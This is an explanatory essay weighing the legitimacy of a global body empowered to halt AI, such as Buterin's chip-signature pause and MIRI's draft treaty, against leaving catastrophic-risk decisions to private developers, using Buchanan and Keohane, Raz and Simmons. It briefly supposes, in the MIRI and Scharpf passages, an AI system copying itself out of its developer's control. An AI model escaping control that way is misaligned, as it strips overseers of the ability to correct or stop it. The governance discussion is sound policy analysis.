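# Is a global body that could halt AI legitimate compared with leaving the risk to private firms?

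## A body that could halt AI, and the firms that decide today

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build today's most capable AI systems. Building them takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in large data centres. Some researchers think the systems these companies are working towards could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction. Several have proposed giving an international authority the power to stop or sharply cut large-scale AI computing worldwide.

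There is no global body that could halt AI (a "halt body"). Much of the argument about creating one is about whether inspectors could find the AI chips and whether rival powers would sign an agreement. Solving those problems would not answer critics who say that a halt body would have no right to order a halt.

### How a halt would work

One of the simplest designs comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain. In *d/acc*, an essay on his own website, Buterin (2025) asked what regulation he would support if the risk from AI were high and superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability at every intellectual task) were perhaps five years off. His first answer was legal liability, which would let people harmed by AI sue its users, deployers or developers. He would turn to a "soft pause" only if liability looked too weak. This would be the ability to cut the world's available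 compute by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment.

Under Buterin's proposal, manufacturers would build a trusted chip into industrial AI hardware but not consumer devices. To keep running, the hardware would need weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one without military ties. The signatures would not be specific to any machine, so the three bodies could renew either every machine in the world or none. Buterin wants this all-or-nothing design because he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe, and he expects that a shutdown enforced only by legal orders would end up exempting them.

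Since the hardware needs all three signatures to keep running, any one signer could halt AI by refusing. Buterin does not specify which bodies would sign or how each would decide. As he describes it, the pause would stop industrial chips that run existing chatbots as well as those that train new models. He calls the scheme a temporary stopgap because he expects that whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. The pause would give people time to build defences against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and mass manipulation.

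The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on extinction risk from AI, envisions a much longer stop. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional machinery for shutting down dangerous AI projects worldwide. A "Halt" is the use of that machinery, and it would cover the deployment of dangerous systems as well as their development. Building the Off Switch would not commit anyone to a Halt. Barnett and Scher think that even people who doubt the extinction argument should want an Off Switch, as protection against terrorism and war.

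They also want the switch to allow several levels of response. An emergency response might deal with an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. A pause of months or years could follow, and then a moratorium, possibly lasting decades, until researchers had good reason to be confident that work could resume safely.

Barnett and Scher say only that the power to halt AI should belong to "a legitimate authority", and give the US government, the UN Security Council and a coalition of states as examples. The US government acting alone would not be an international body, and each of the Security Council's five permanent members has a veto. Barnett and Scher's definition requires legitimacy, but they list the detailed design that might achieve it among their open research questions.

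In November 2025 MIRI supplied much of that detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which drafts a treaty article by article. The coalition would be led by an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. The Council could admit others, and the drafters hope that nearly all states would join the coalition, but the Council would keep control. Its decisions would need consensus, and each member could veto the decisions of the technical body that tracks chips and monitors their use. States outside the Council could recommend amendments, but only the Council's members would need to agree for an amendment to take effect. The head of the technical body could change the compute limits at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the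 Council's approval.

The treaty would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a system. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to report the run in advance and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Leading models in 2025 exceeded the 10²⁴ limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed the limit by mid-2025. Existing systems could stay in service, unlike under Buterin's pause, and the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

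States would also have to forbid research into better training methods, the part of the plan that Scher and colleagues like least. They include the ban because better algorithms would let developers reach the same capability with less computation, and eventually without approval. On the trend they cite, improved algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a capability that now takes 10²⁴ operations would, in a little over four years, take fewer than 10²², the level below which developers need no approval.

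Enforcement depends on controlling AI chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few firms. Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state would move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities open to inspection. If a state kept pursuing superintelligence, the others would normally begin with sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage its projects, seize its chips or destroy them by military force, even if it had never signed the treaty. The Council would review whether each such action was necessary and proportionate.

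The treaty has no end date. A state could leave on twelve months' notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters as it left and would remain a possible target afterwards. Scher and colleagues suggest that the restrictions might lift once alignment researchers had a years-long record of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They conceded in 2025 that the political will for such a treaty did not exist.

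Under both Buterin's scheme and the treaty, a single refusal is enough to keep the restriction in place, whether it comes from one of three signing bodies or from one of two governments. That makes a halt hard to undo by pressuring one party, but it also gives each party a good deal of leverage over everyone else, which is one reason people fear that somebody would abuse the power.

### What developers decide now

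Without a global body that could halt AI, frontier developers decide how much risk to take, within whatever law applies to them. In November 2025, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported that the US Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their systems for safety, so the companies largely policed themselves. However, Rogelberg (2025), in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, an article that Fortune updated in February 2026, counted 38 US states that had adopted transparency and safety measures of some kind.

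Within those limits, a developer chooses the size, training methods and aim of the systems it trains. Barnett and Scher point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all explicitly aim to build systems that outdo people at most intellectual tasks. The developer also chooses what to release and to whom, and some of these choices are permanent. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, it cannot recall the copies. Even MIRI's treaty would let people keep using models whose weights had already been published, and would restrict only their further training.

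The same company also decides when to pause, for instance after a worrying result on a test it usually runs itself. Anthropic has a team that tests each new version of its model Claude for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and CBS News reports that most major developers have something similar. A company that pauses alone may achieve little beyond falling behind its competitors. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the whole United States paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

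Finally, someone in the company has to decide what risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 per cent (quoted by Scher and colleagues), yet his company still builds frontier systems. That may be reckless, or it may be the best option for a worried developer whose rivals will carry on anyway. Either way, the company itself got to decide whether the risk was worth taking.

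Barnett and Scher describe these as decisions for chief executives or boards. Most of the people the decisions could harm are neither shareholders nor employees, and many have never used the firms' products. Exposing other people to a chance of harm in this way is risk imposition, even if the harm never comes.

### What it would take for a halt body to be legitimate

A body that could halt AI would issue rules to everyone and enforce them, which firms mostly do not do. Legitimacy is the right to do this, usually called the right to rule. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) explains what this right means for international bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). On this account, an institution is legitimate if its officials are morally justified in making rules and trying to secure compliance, and if the people under the rules have a certain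 kind of moral reason to follow them, or at least not to obstruct others who do.

The reason has to be content-independent, meaning it does not depend on the merits of the particular rule. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a club. Suppose a member of a tennis club has agreed to follow its rules, one of which limits each booking to an hour. She thinks the limit is silly because the courts are half empty. She still has a reason to leave when her hour is up, because she agreed to the rules, and she would have the same reason to follow a ninety-minute limit.

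The legitimacy of a body that could halt AI depends on whether people who disagree with its orders have a moral reason to comply, beyond fear of what will happen if they refuse. A data centre owner who already believes the next training run is too dangerous will switch off without an order, so the order makes a difference to owners who think the danger is exaggerated.

Perceived legitimacy is the widespread belief that an institution has the right to rule. A government may win that belief through skilful propaganda without having the right, and a sound new agency may have the right before anyone has heard of it. Buchanan and Keohane observe that people who argue over whether the WTO is legitimate are not disagreeing about what the public believes. Belief still matters in practice, because Buchanan and Keohane expect international institutions to thrive only if democratic publics accept them.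 A halt to AI that depended on inspectors, chip makers and dozens of governments would need a great deal of acceptance.

If enough governments ratified MIRI's treaty by the proper procedures, the body it created would be lawful. Buchanan and Keohane deny that ratification is enough to make such a body legitimate, because many of the governments that sign treaties abuse their own citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on.

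Legitimacy also does not require full justice. People disagree too much about what is just for justice to be the test, and Buchanan and Keohane add that making the world more just requires working institutions. A body that could halt AI might distribute the burdens of a halt unfairly and still deserve compliance while its critics pressed for reform, as long as the injustice was not extreme.

Good results do not confer the right to rule either. If a chip company secretly put a kill switch in all its products and used it wisely to avert a disaster, people might be grateful, but the company would not have gained the right to give such orders. Buchanan and Keohane hold that institutions should do more than leave everyone better off than they would be with no institution. They were writing about bodies such as the WTO, which generally lack coercive power of their own. An authority whose members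 may bomb a data centre is closer to a state in that respect, so a standard suited to the WTO may be too weak for it.

Democratic election is the familiar source of legitimacy for states, but a body that could halt AI could not draw on it. Buchanan and Keohane saw no political structure through which the world's people could control a global institution, and no worldwide public that regularly discusses common affairs. A federation of existing states would not solve the problem, because many of those states are undemocratic. Buchanan and Keohane expected none of this to change in the foreseeable future. MIRI's treaty would begin with a Council of two governments. Only one of them faces competitive elections, and together they govern little more than a fifth of humanity.

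Nobody elected the people who run the firms either. Rogelberg reports that in a television interview broadcast in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one."

A global body that could halt AI would have no mandate from a world electorate, but the firms that make these decisions today don't have one either. Does the firms' lack of a mandate affect how much it matters that the body would lack one?

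## The case for judging a halt body against private decisions

On the comparative view, the legitimacy of a halt body depends in part on how it compares with the private baseline, the present situation in which frontier developers decide. People who hold this view can admit that a halt body would lack a mandate from the people it ruled. They argue that refusing to create the body leaves another unelected group in charge.

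The argument has three premises about how things stand, a fourth about what needs justifying, and a conclusion:

1. Whether an institution has the right to rule depends partly on what would happen without it.
2. Without a halt body, a few frontier developers settle how much catastrophic risk to take, and everyone bears that risk.
3. Most of the people who bear the risk have no say in those decisions.
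4. If a few people expose everyone else to catastrophic risk without giving them a say, that arrangement needs a justification, just as a new institution would.
5. So having no halt body is not a neutral default, and anyone who judges a halt body should compare it with the private baseline.

Premises 2 and 3 are factual and depend on how AI companies currently work, including how far courts, legislatures and customers restrain them. The philosophical dispute is mostly about premises 1 and 4.

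A decision not to create a new power can need defending, though many people would reject premise 4 because they think only someone proposing such a power has anything to defend. Suppose a town has no fire code and a fireworks factory stands next to a school. The factory's owner decides how much danger the children live with. If the town council votes down a fire code, it has in effect chosen to let the owner go on deciding, and parents can reasonably ask why.

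A critic could accept this and still say that the two choices are not morally equivalent. Robert Keohane, the political scientist who co-wrote the 2006 article on global institutions, argued in *Governance and Legitimacy* (2007), a lecture partly about the war in Iraq, that committing an injustice is worse than letting one happen, especially for someone who cannot improve matters in the long run. On this view, a halt body that wrongly shut down a company would do worse than a government that left a reckless developer alone, because the government would only be allowing an injustice.

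The distinction weakens premise 4, but governments are actively involved in private development because they enforce the contracts and property rights that developers rely on to get chips and data centres. The qualification about the long run is also important, because a halt body is meant to improve long-run outcomes. The private baseline therefore needs a justification, though perhaps a less demanding one than a body with the power to coerce would need.

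### Why Buchanan and Keohane make benefit comparative

Buchanan and Keohane give the fullest defence of Premise 1, though they did not write about AI. They reached it after rejecting two simpler standards for global institutions, the consent of states and global democracy.

Abusive governments have no legitimacy to pass on, and Buchanan and Keohane also reject requiring every state's consent as a practical safeguard for weak countries against strong ones. They argue that this would give tyrannies a veto over any institution, however valuable. They also think weak states have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than from the same states acting outside one. If a halt body needed unanimous consent to be legitimate, a single dictator with a data centre could deprive it of legitimacy by refusing to sign.

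Counting only the consent of democratic states is more plausible, but Buchanan and Keohane find it insufficient too. A poor democracy can hardly refuse to join the WTO, because staying out would harm it so much, and consent given under such pressure does not confer much legitimacy. (A halt body that could bomb a non-member's data centres would leave even less choice.) Officials also make many decisions that no voter has considered, and an international body moves those decisions even further from voters. A democratic government also answers to its own citizens and may ignore the foreigners its decisions harm.

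They still presume strongly that a legitimate institution needs the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights, but this presumption can give way in some cases. If a democracy were waging an unjust war, its opposition would hardly discredit an institution set up to restrain such wars. A defender of a halt body could say the same about a democracy that refused to restrain a developer whose work endangered people abroad. But the refusing government would probably deny that the danger was real, so the comparison would persuade only people who already believe it is.

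The main argument against global democracy is that its preconditions, such as a worldwide public, do not exist. Buchanan and Keohane point out that a democracy worth having needs a free press, an active civil society and checks on officials as well as elections.

Having rejected both standards, they start from what global institutions are for. People have reason to support them chiefly because they provide benefits that are not available otherwise. Buchanan and Keohane then set three substantive criteria:

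- **Minimal moral acceptability:** the institution does not persist in violating basic human rights, such as the rights to physical security, liberty and subsistence.
- **Comparative benefit:** it provides benefits that people could not get without it, and no better institution is readily available.
- **Institutional integrity:** its conduct roughly matches its own procedures and stated goals.

An institution must also give outsiders the information they need to judge it, and let them challenge whom it answers to and by what standard. Its claim to rule grows stronger as it meets more of the criteria and meets them more fully.

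An institution's benefit should therefore be compared both with having no institution and with having a different one. Its legitimacy comes into question if another institution would do significantly better, would be feasible and morally acceptable, and would not cost too much to set up. Keohane's test was to ask "as compared to what?" A small difference would not count. *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, a later article by Buchanan and Keohane on the UN Security Council, explains that institutions would be too unstable if each lost its legitimacy whenever somebody thought of a slightly more efficient one.

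An institution's usefulness doesn't by itself give it the right to rule, but it can give people a reason to obey when the benefits depend on coordination. Institutions can provide many of their benefits only if the parties treat the rules as binding instead of reconsidering each one on its merits. If each AI developer obeyed only the halt orders it agreed with, the most optimistic developer would carry on, and the others would lose much of their reason to stop. Anyone with reason to want the benefit of a halt therefore has some reason to follow the order even while doubting it. In Buchanan and Keohane's account, this reason counts only if the institution also meets the moral requirements, since otherwise the objections to it could outweigh the good it does.

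### When a flawed institution can still be legitimate

The three criteria are not strictly necessary. Buchanan and Keohane allow that in extraordinary circumstances an institution might fail one or two of them and still be legitimate. This could happen if three conditions held together:

- no other institutional arrangement was feasible and accessible;
- the situation without any institution was sufficiently grim;
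- people had grounds to think the institution was both able and willing to put its fault right.

Their example is an institution that lacks integrity but provides important protection for basic human rights when the alternatives are even less acceptable. But gradually freeing up trade would not excuse an institution that abused human rights.

Buchanan and Keohane cite research by the political scientist Randall Stone, who found that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s relaxed its lending rules for countries with rich and powerful patrons. If the Council in MIRI's draft treaty similarly overlooked breaches of the compute limits by its own two members while enforcing them strictly against other countries, that would be a failure of integrity.

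The lack of a feasible alternative is the hardest condition to show. Buterin would try legal liability before a pause, and there are other ways to regulate AI without a global halt. A Council with more members might also be a feasible alternative to a Council of two. This condition requires a comparison with other institutions, so the danger of leaving decisions to private firms has no bearing on it, however frightening that danger is.

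It looks easier to show that leaving the risk to private firms is a grim baseline. If Amodei's estimate of a 10 to 25 per cent chance of civilisational catastrophe is anywhere near right, that baseline is grim by any standard. But the estimate is one person's judgement about something that has never happened, and other people think the danger is far smaller. The halt body would also have to reduce the danger. If it cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 19 per cent, the outlook would be almost as grim with the body as without it.

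Even a long record may not settle how much good an institution does. When Buchanan and Keohane assessed the Security Council, they found comparative benefit the hardest criterion to apply, because it meant estimating what would have happened without the Council. They did not credit it with the smaller scale of war after 1945, which nuclear weapons and changing attitudes to war could also explain. They relied on studies that found a positive net effect from UN peacekeeping. A halt body would have no such evidence at the start, and perhaps not later either, because if it stopped AI development and no catastrophe followed, people would still disagree about whether one would have happened otherwise.

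MIRI's draft gives little reason to expect that the fault would be corrected. Since the Council controls amendments, the two governments that benefited from lax enforcement would decide whether to end it. The UN Security Council has a similar problem. Buchanan and Keohane describe its permanent members' veto as firmly entrenched and see no compelling moral justification for it.

A halt body might do better if states had to reaffirm its founding treaty from time to time, an option Buchanan and Keohane suggest for international institutions in their 2006 article. If the body lapsed without that reaffirmation, its members would have a reason to fix faults that other states complained about. MIRI's draft treaty has no end date, so members would not face that pressure.

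Keohane's lecture is stricter about what a grim alternative can excuse. He treats minimal moral acceptability and comparative benefit as indispensable, and would "lower the bar" only for integrity and for openness and accountability. He judged that the Iraqi government of 2007 failed both indispensable criteria, partly because it committed torture and murder or left them unpunished. Had it met them, he would have been inclined to forgive its hypocrisy and secrecy. By this standard, a halt body could perhaps keep its legitimacy despite favouring its own members, but not while persistently violating people's basic rights.

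### Why a developer in a race might do better to obey

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's normal justification thesis offers another way to support premise 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), the thesis holds that a person normally has authority over someone who is "likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by accepting that person's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

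Two further claims go with this one. The first is that an authority should base its directives on reasons its subjects already have. The second is that the directives then replace those reasons when the subjects decide what to do. For instance, people already have a reason to pay a fair share towards common goods. A tax law sets what each person owes, and taxpayers follow it instead of working out a fair share themselves.

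Suppose the head of an AI company thinks the next generation of systems has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if every company continues, 9 per cent if only hers stops, and 1 per cent if they all stop. She has a strong reason not to endanger everybody. But stopping alone would remove only one percentage point of risk, and could remove none if the rivals who took the lead in her place were less careful. She may well decide to continue. If the heads of the other companies reason the same way, they will all continue, although each would prefer that everyone stopped.

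This can happen because the companies lack a way to stop together, even if none of them is greedy or mistaken about the danger. If a halt body ordered all of them to stop, and each expected the others to comply, obeying would remove nine points of risk. The company head would act better on the reason she already had, as Raz's thesis requires. He calls the ability to secure this kind of coordination a major factor, perhaps the main one, in the legitimacy of political authorities.

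Raz also mentions bias and weakness of resolve as reasons to defer to someone else's judgement. A company whose investors are waiting for a launch is exposed to both. A halt body that could see every company's test results might know more than any one company. The body could also be biased, especially if its members wanted a military advantage. An order to stop that served only to protect one government's lead in AI would not rest on reasons the developers already had, so the thesis would not support it.

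On Raz's account, authority covers only the people who would do better by obeying, and only the orders that help them do so. A halt body might therefore have authority over a frontier developer but not over a hospital that uses an old model to read X-rays. The hospital adds little or nothing to the risk of catastrophe, and it has patients to treat. Buterin's pause could still shut off the hospital's chips in a data centre along with everyone else's. The hospital would have a reason to accept that only if exempting it would undermine the halt for the companies creating the risk. MIRI's treaty would let the hospital keep its existing system, so it makes fewer demands that need this justification.

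Raz adds that on some matters it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whom government psychologists could steer towards better friendships than he would choose himself. It may still be better for him to choose his own. This reasoning hardly applies to a company's decision that might kill strangers.

Raz's account gives the public's say no role. The philosopher David Rondel argued in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* (2012) that it cannot explain the authority of democratic decisions, because that authority does not come entirely from how sound the decisions tend to be. Other critics think that political authority requires a special bond between rulers and ruled. Raz took up this objection in *The Problem of Authority*, where he considered whether consent or membership of a community could create such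 a bond.

This matters for the comparative view because premise 3 is a complaint about people having no say. On Raz's account alone, that complaint counts for little. An unusually careful AI company could even have authority over its rivals, if they would handle the risk better by following its instructions. Raz can explain why a developer should obey a halt body, but to explain what is wrong with leaving the public out, a defender of the comparative view also needs something like Buchanan and Keohane's requirement that outsiders can examine and challenge an institution.

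### Three ways a bad alternative could "lower the bar"

Keohane's phrase about lowering the bar has at least three possible meanings when people apply it to a halt body:

- **A waiver.** The institution no longer has to meet some requirement, such as openness.
- **A shift in the burden of proof.** The requirement stays, but people should treat the institution as legitimate until somebody shows that it fails.
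- **The same bar for firms.** The requirement stays where it was, and the firms have to meet it too. They fail.

These can lead to different verdicts, though they are easy to confuse. Suppose a Council of two governments orders every developer in the world to stop training large models for six months. The Council says it has evidence of a new danger but doesn't publish it or let any outsider see it. A developer in Canada, which has no seat on the Council, wants to continue training. Two months later, independent experts show that the Council could have released the evidence safely and kept it secret only to avoid embarrassment. Assume also that the outlook is grim if the risk is left to private firms, that no better institution is available, and that the Council respects basic rights.

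| Reading | When the order arrives | After the experts report |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The Council is legitimate, and the developer has a reason to obey. | The Council is still legitimate, because it did not have to be open. |
| Shift in the burden of proof | The Council is legitimate for the time being. | The Council loses its legitimacy unless it can answer the experts. |
| Same bar for firms | The Council is not legitimate. Firms that hide their own evidence fail too. | Nothing changes. |

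On the last reading, the Canadian developer has no duty to obey the Council merely because the Council gave the order. It also cannot claim the right to decide for itself, since it keeps its own evidence from the people it might harm. It would have to judge the order on its merits, and should still stop if the next training run really was dangerous.

This is a useful reply to critics who hold a halt body to a high standard and the firms to none. It does not show that the halt body has the right to rule, because the firms' failure to meet a standard does not mean the Council meets it. The right standard for firms may also differ from the one for a halt body, because firms expose the public to risk but mostly do not issue rules to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* notes that recent philosophers tend to find it too narrow to apply the idea of legitimacy only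 to states, but the wider setting it discusses is international and global institutions.

Buchanan and Keohane come closest to waiving a requirement in their exception for grim circumstances, but the exception applies only if the institution has the will to correct its fault. A Council that kept secrets to spare itself embarrassment would risk losing the exception after the experts reported. Elsewhere they write in terms of a burden of proof, describing presumptions that an institution might or might not rebut. They do not say that a bad alternative removes a requirement permanently.

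Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who commented on Keohane's lecture, argued that if standards fall because a government is too weak to meet them, they should rise again as it becomes more capable. A halt body might be excused for secrecy in the first weeks of an emergency, when officials are trying to contain an AI system that has copied itself out of its developer's control. Secrecy would be much harder to excuse in the fifth year of a moratorium, when the body would have had time to set up independent review.

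A waiver without a time limit would also be easy to abuse, since there is nearly always a worse alternative to point to. Keohane thought that Pervez Musharraf's undemocratic government in Pakistan might pass his test because it was easy to imagine a more brutal successor. He recognised that this could make the standard look too flexible, but replied that Robert Mugabe's government in Zimbabwe failed the test because Mugabe had once governed the country much better. A new halt body would have no past record to compare it with, and its supporters could always describe a worse catastrophe than the one its critics had in mind.

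### What follows from the argument

People might draw a weak or a strong conclusion from the comparative view. The weak one is that a halt body with serious flaws can be legitimate. The strong one is that any halt body is legitimate if it is better than leaving the risk to private firms.

The premises support the weak conclusion well, and Buchanan and Keohane's assessment of the Security Council is a real example of the kind of judgement involved. They rate the Council poorly on transparency because its most important negotiations are secret. They also note that no court can review its decisions, and that it failed to take serious steps against mass killing in Rwanda and Bosnia. They still judge it legitimate, because they think it brings significant benefits compared with having no such body and generally respects human rights in operations under its own control. Whether that reasoning also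 applies to a body with its own power to coerce is a separate dispute.

The strong conclusion does not follow, because under Premise 1 legitimacy depends only *partly* on what would happen without the institution. A halt body could improve on the private baseline and still imprison researchers without trial, or be much worse than another institution states could have set up instead. Buchanan and Keohane reject the strong conclusion, and in both articles they require institutions to do more than improve on the situation without them.

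Having to choose between options does not make the best one legitimate. Keohane considered three ways of governing Iraq: Saddam Hussein's regime, rule by the United States and the elected government of 2007. He concluded that all three were illegitimate, and he found it hard to see any government that would be legitimate. Some were presumably better than others, but being the best available did not give any of them the right to rule. The same could be true of a halt body and the firms.

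The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Thomas Christiano that counts against using Raz's account to support the strong conclusion. Raz's normal justification thesis makes authority depend on whether people do better by their own reasons if they obey. In Christiano's case, George opposes the Nazis, who ask him to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he knows he would be worse at the job than anyone else they might appoint. By following their orders badly, he slows down their weapons production. He does better by his own reasons if he obeys, so the thesis seems to imply that the Nazis have authority over him, which is very hard to believe.

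Some of Raz's defenders reply that the Nazis have a power to change what George ought to do, but that this is not legitimate authority. Others would add conditions, such as that an authority must be trustworthy and accept responsibility for its power over others. Either reply blocks the strong conclusion, because on both views a person can have good reason to follow an order from someone who has no right to give it.

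The strong conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that started the argument. Suppose the most cautious AI company hacked its rivals' data centres, shut them down and announced that it would decide when anyone could train a large model again. If the race was as dangerous as the company believed, the world might be safer. The strong conclusion would then make the company a legitimate ruler, because it would be a halt body that improved on the private baseline. But a few unelected people would still be deciding how much risk everyone else had to live with, and nobody else would have any more say than before.

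## The case that a coercive authority must meet its own standard

On the threshold view, a body that coerces people must meet a fixed standard before it has any right to rule them, however bad things would be without it. The cautious company that shut down its rivals' data centres would fail that standard, and a Council of governments that did the same thing by treaty might fail it too. People who hold this view can agree that private firms are running an intolerable risk, but they deny that the firms' conduct gives a body that could halt AI a right it would otherwise lack.

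### Why a useful institution may have no right to command

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the political philosopher Simmons (1999) separates two questions about states. The first, which he calls justification, is whether a certain kind of state is worth having. It is if it is morally acceptable and people would do better with it than under any feasible arrangement without a state. The second, which he calls legitimacy, is whether a state has the right to rule a particular person, meaning that it alone may impose legal duties on her, that she owes it compliance, and that it may force her if she refuses. Following John Locke, Simmons thinks a state becomes legitimate for a person through her free consent, so it may have the right to rule one person but not her neighbour.

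Simmons compares the state to a business. An insurance company may be efficient, charitable and good value, and may treat its customers perfectly, but that does not entitle it to sign you up without your consent and send you a bill. Simmons grants that states can do things businesses can't, such as suppressing violence and enforcing rights, but he thinks no amount of usefulness gives either one a right to make unwilling people take part.

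Suppose a halt body would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20 per cent to 2 per cent. On Simmons's account, that is a strong reason to create the body and a reason for everyone not to undermine it, but it would not oblige a developer that had never agreed to the body's rules to obey them.

Even justifying an institution takes more than showing that it is better than the current situation or the worst imaginable one. Simmons makes this point in a note replying to Thomas Hobbes, who seems to have believed that any state is better than none. Buchanan and Keohane also ask for more than such a comparison.

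Simmons concludes that no existing state is legitimate for even a majority of its subjects. Fives, in *Authority plurality and anarchist scepticism*, describes him as perhaps the most important sceptic of the past four decades about the duty to obey the law. Simmons also thinks that illegitimacy comes in degrees, and that states become more legitimate as they come closer to being voluntary associations. A body with the power to halt AI would be far from a voluntary association, because it would coerce people worldwide, almost none of whom had consented. Pointing out that France and Canada also lack legitimacy would therefore not fully answer the objection to such a body.

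### When people endanger one another

Immanuel Kant thought that people could have a duty to accept a common authority without having consented to it. As Simmons reports the argument, everyone has a right to freedom, but nobody can enjoy it securely without shared law. People who live side by side without such law threaten one another simply by being there. Each of them therefore has a duty to submit to shared law, and can insist that the others do so too.

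This fits AI developers better than the insurance example does. A developer that refuses a halt leaves everyone else exposed, while someone who refuses insurance mostly bears the loss herself. The developer also judges its own case when it decides whether its system is safe. Simmons includes this problem among Locke's reasons for having states, since people are biased in their own favour and don't always know what is right.

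Simmons finds several gaps in Kant's argument:

- A person who stays out of the state but respects other people's rights is only a minor threat to them.
- States can solve the problems that justify them if most people take part, so they don't need everyone.
- A duty to join some political society is not a duty to obey the particular one that claims you.

The first two points apply to a hermit but not to a frontier developer. A state can safely ignore a hermit who pays no taxes, but a halt could fail if even one company able to train a dangerous system refuses to stop.

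Simmons allows for cases like this. He says people may decline to join an arrangement that others badly need, but only if it can succeed without them. He also accepts that someone can be obliged to obey without consenting, if accepting membership is the only way to fulfil another moral duty. A developer has a duty not to expose strangers to a serious chance of death.

The developer may not need to obey a halt body to fulfil that duty, because it could stop on its own. On Simmons's view, people owe others only a fair share of the effort needed to keep everyone safe, and a company that stops has arguably done its share even if its rivals carry on. But sometimes nobody can work out a fair share alone. If two very large training runs a year were tolerable but ten were not, each of ten companies might sincerely believe its own run should be one of the two. The companies would then need a common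 rule, and the exception would apply.

Simmons also writes that if an institution cannot survive without unwilling participants, that shows it has no right to coerce them. On this view, a company could be wrong to refuse a halt even though neither the halt body nor anyone else had the right to compel it. Many people will find this hard to accept when the company's refusal might kill them.

His last point is more troublesome for a Kantian. Suppose Washington leads one halt coalition and Beijing leads another, each with its own compute limits. A developer in Singapore may have a duty to accept a common authority, but that duty doesn't determine which coalition it should obey. The choice would be easier if only one coalition had inspectors and the other was just a plan. But it would then depend on which side had managed to build a working institution, and a Kantian still has to explain how building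 one gives anyone a right.

Some modern philosophers in Kant's tradition base legitimacy on what reasonable people would accept. John Rawls held that political power is legitimate if it follows a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens might be expected to endorse. Simmons objects that Rawls counts people as reasonable partly because they are willing to look for shared political terms. This excludes committed individualists and some pacifists without answering their objections. It could also exclude someone who opposed any global authority over computing.

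Kant's argument is the strongest basis for giving a body that could halt AI authority over the companies whose work creates the danger, but it supports authority over people who endanger nobody much less.

### Whether firms need a right to rule

A critic might also say that comparing a halt body with private firms is a category mistake. A halt body would claim the power to change what other people must do. If its Council lowered the compute limit, a training run that was allowed the day before could become a breach. A firm that releases a model may make the world more dangerous, but it doesn't impose a new duty on anyone or claim that anyone must obey it. On this view, asking whether OpenAI has the right to rule is like asking whether a chemical plant does. The plant may be unsafe, but that doesn't affect whether the mayor has the right to govern.

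The definitions in Scherz's *Tying Legitimacy to Political Power* (2019) give this objection some support. She defines political power as the authority to set rules, which includes applying and sometimes enforcing them. An institution is legitimate if it really can change people's rights and duties in this way. She applies her standards only to formal institutions that claim people's compliance, and she thinks a rule is more of a problem when it binds people who had no say in it than when it only affects them.

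One answer to the objection draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of domination, which Scherz summarises as a capacity to interfere arbitrarily with people who do not jointly control it. A family that owned a dam above a town would have this capacity even if it had never flooded anyone and gave no orders. The townspeople would still depend on the family's judgement for their lives, with no way to inspect the dam or overrule a decision about it. The family's power would need a justification even if the family were careful, because the town would have no protection if it stopped being careful.

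Frontier developers are in a similar position, to the extent that nobody outside them can check their decisions. The analogy is imperfect because the family could flood the town on purpose, whereas a developer that lost control of an AI system would not intend the harm, and some people would hesitate to call that interference. But the townspeople's complaint is mainly that they depend on somebody else's unchecked decision, and the public can make the same complaint about developers.

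Buterin's scheme makes the category-mistake objection harder to defend. The three signing bodies would halt AI by withholding a signature, which would shut down the chips, rather than by ordering anyone to stop. Governments would presumably have to make manufacturers fit the special chips, but the pause itself would impose no duty on anyone. If firms don't need legitimacy because they issue no commands, the signers wouldn't need it either. Few people who worry about a halt body would accept that. They are more likely to say that unchecked power over others needs a justification even when no one issues commands, and this applies to firms as well.

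The standards for firms and rulers may still differ. *Legitimacy beyond the state* (Adams, Scherz and Schmelzle, 2019) introduces a collection of essays about actors that hold significant global power without functioning like states. The essays share the idea that an actor's purpose and circumstances shape what it must do to be legitimate. On this view, people can ask whether a developer's power is legitimate without expecting the developer to hold elections.

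The halt body could also dominate people. Most of the world could not check two governments that had the power to shut down data centres anywhere, so replacing a few companies with a Council of two might only change who dominates. The remedy for domination is to give the people under the halt body a share of control over it, and the firms' record has no bearing on whether they have that share.

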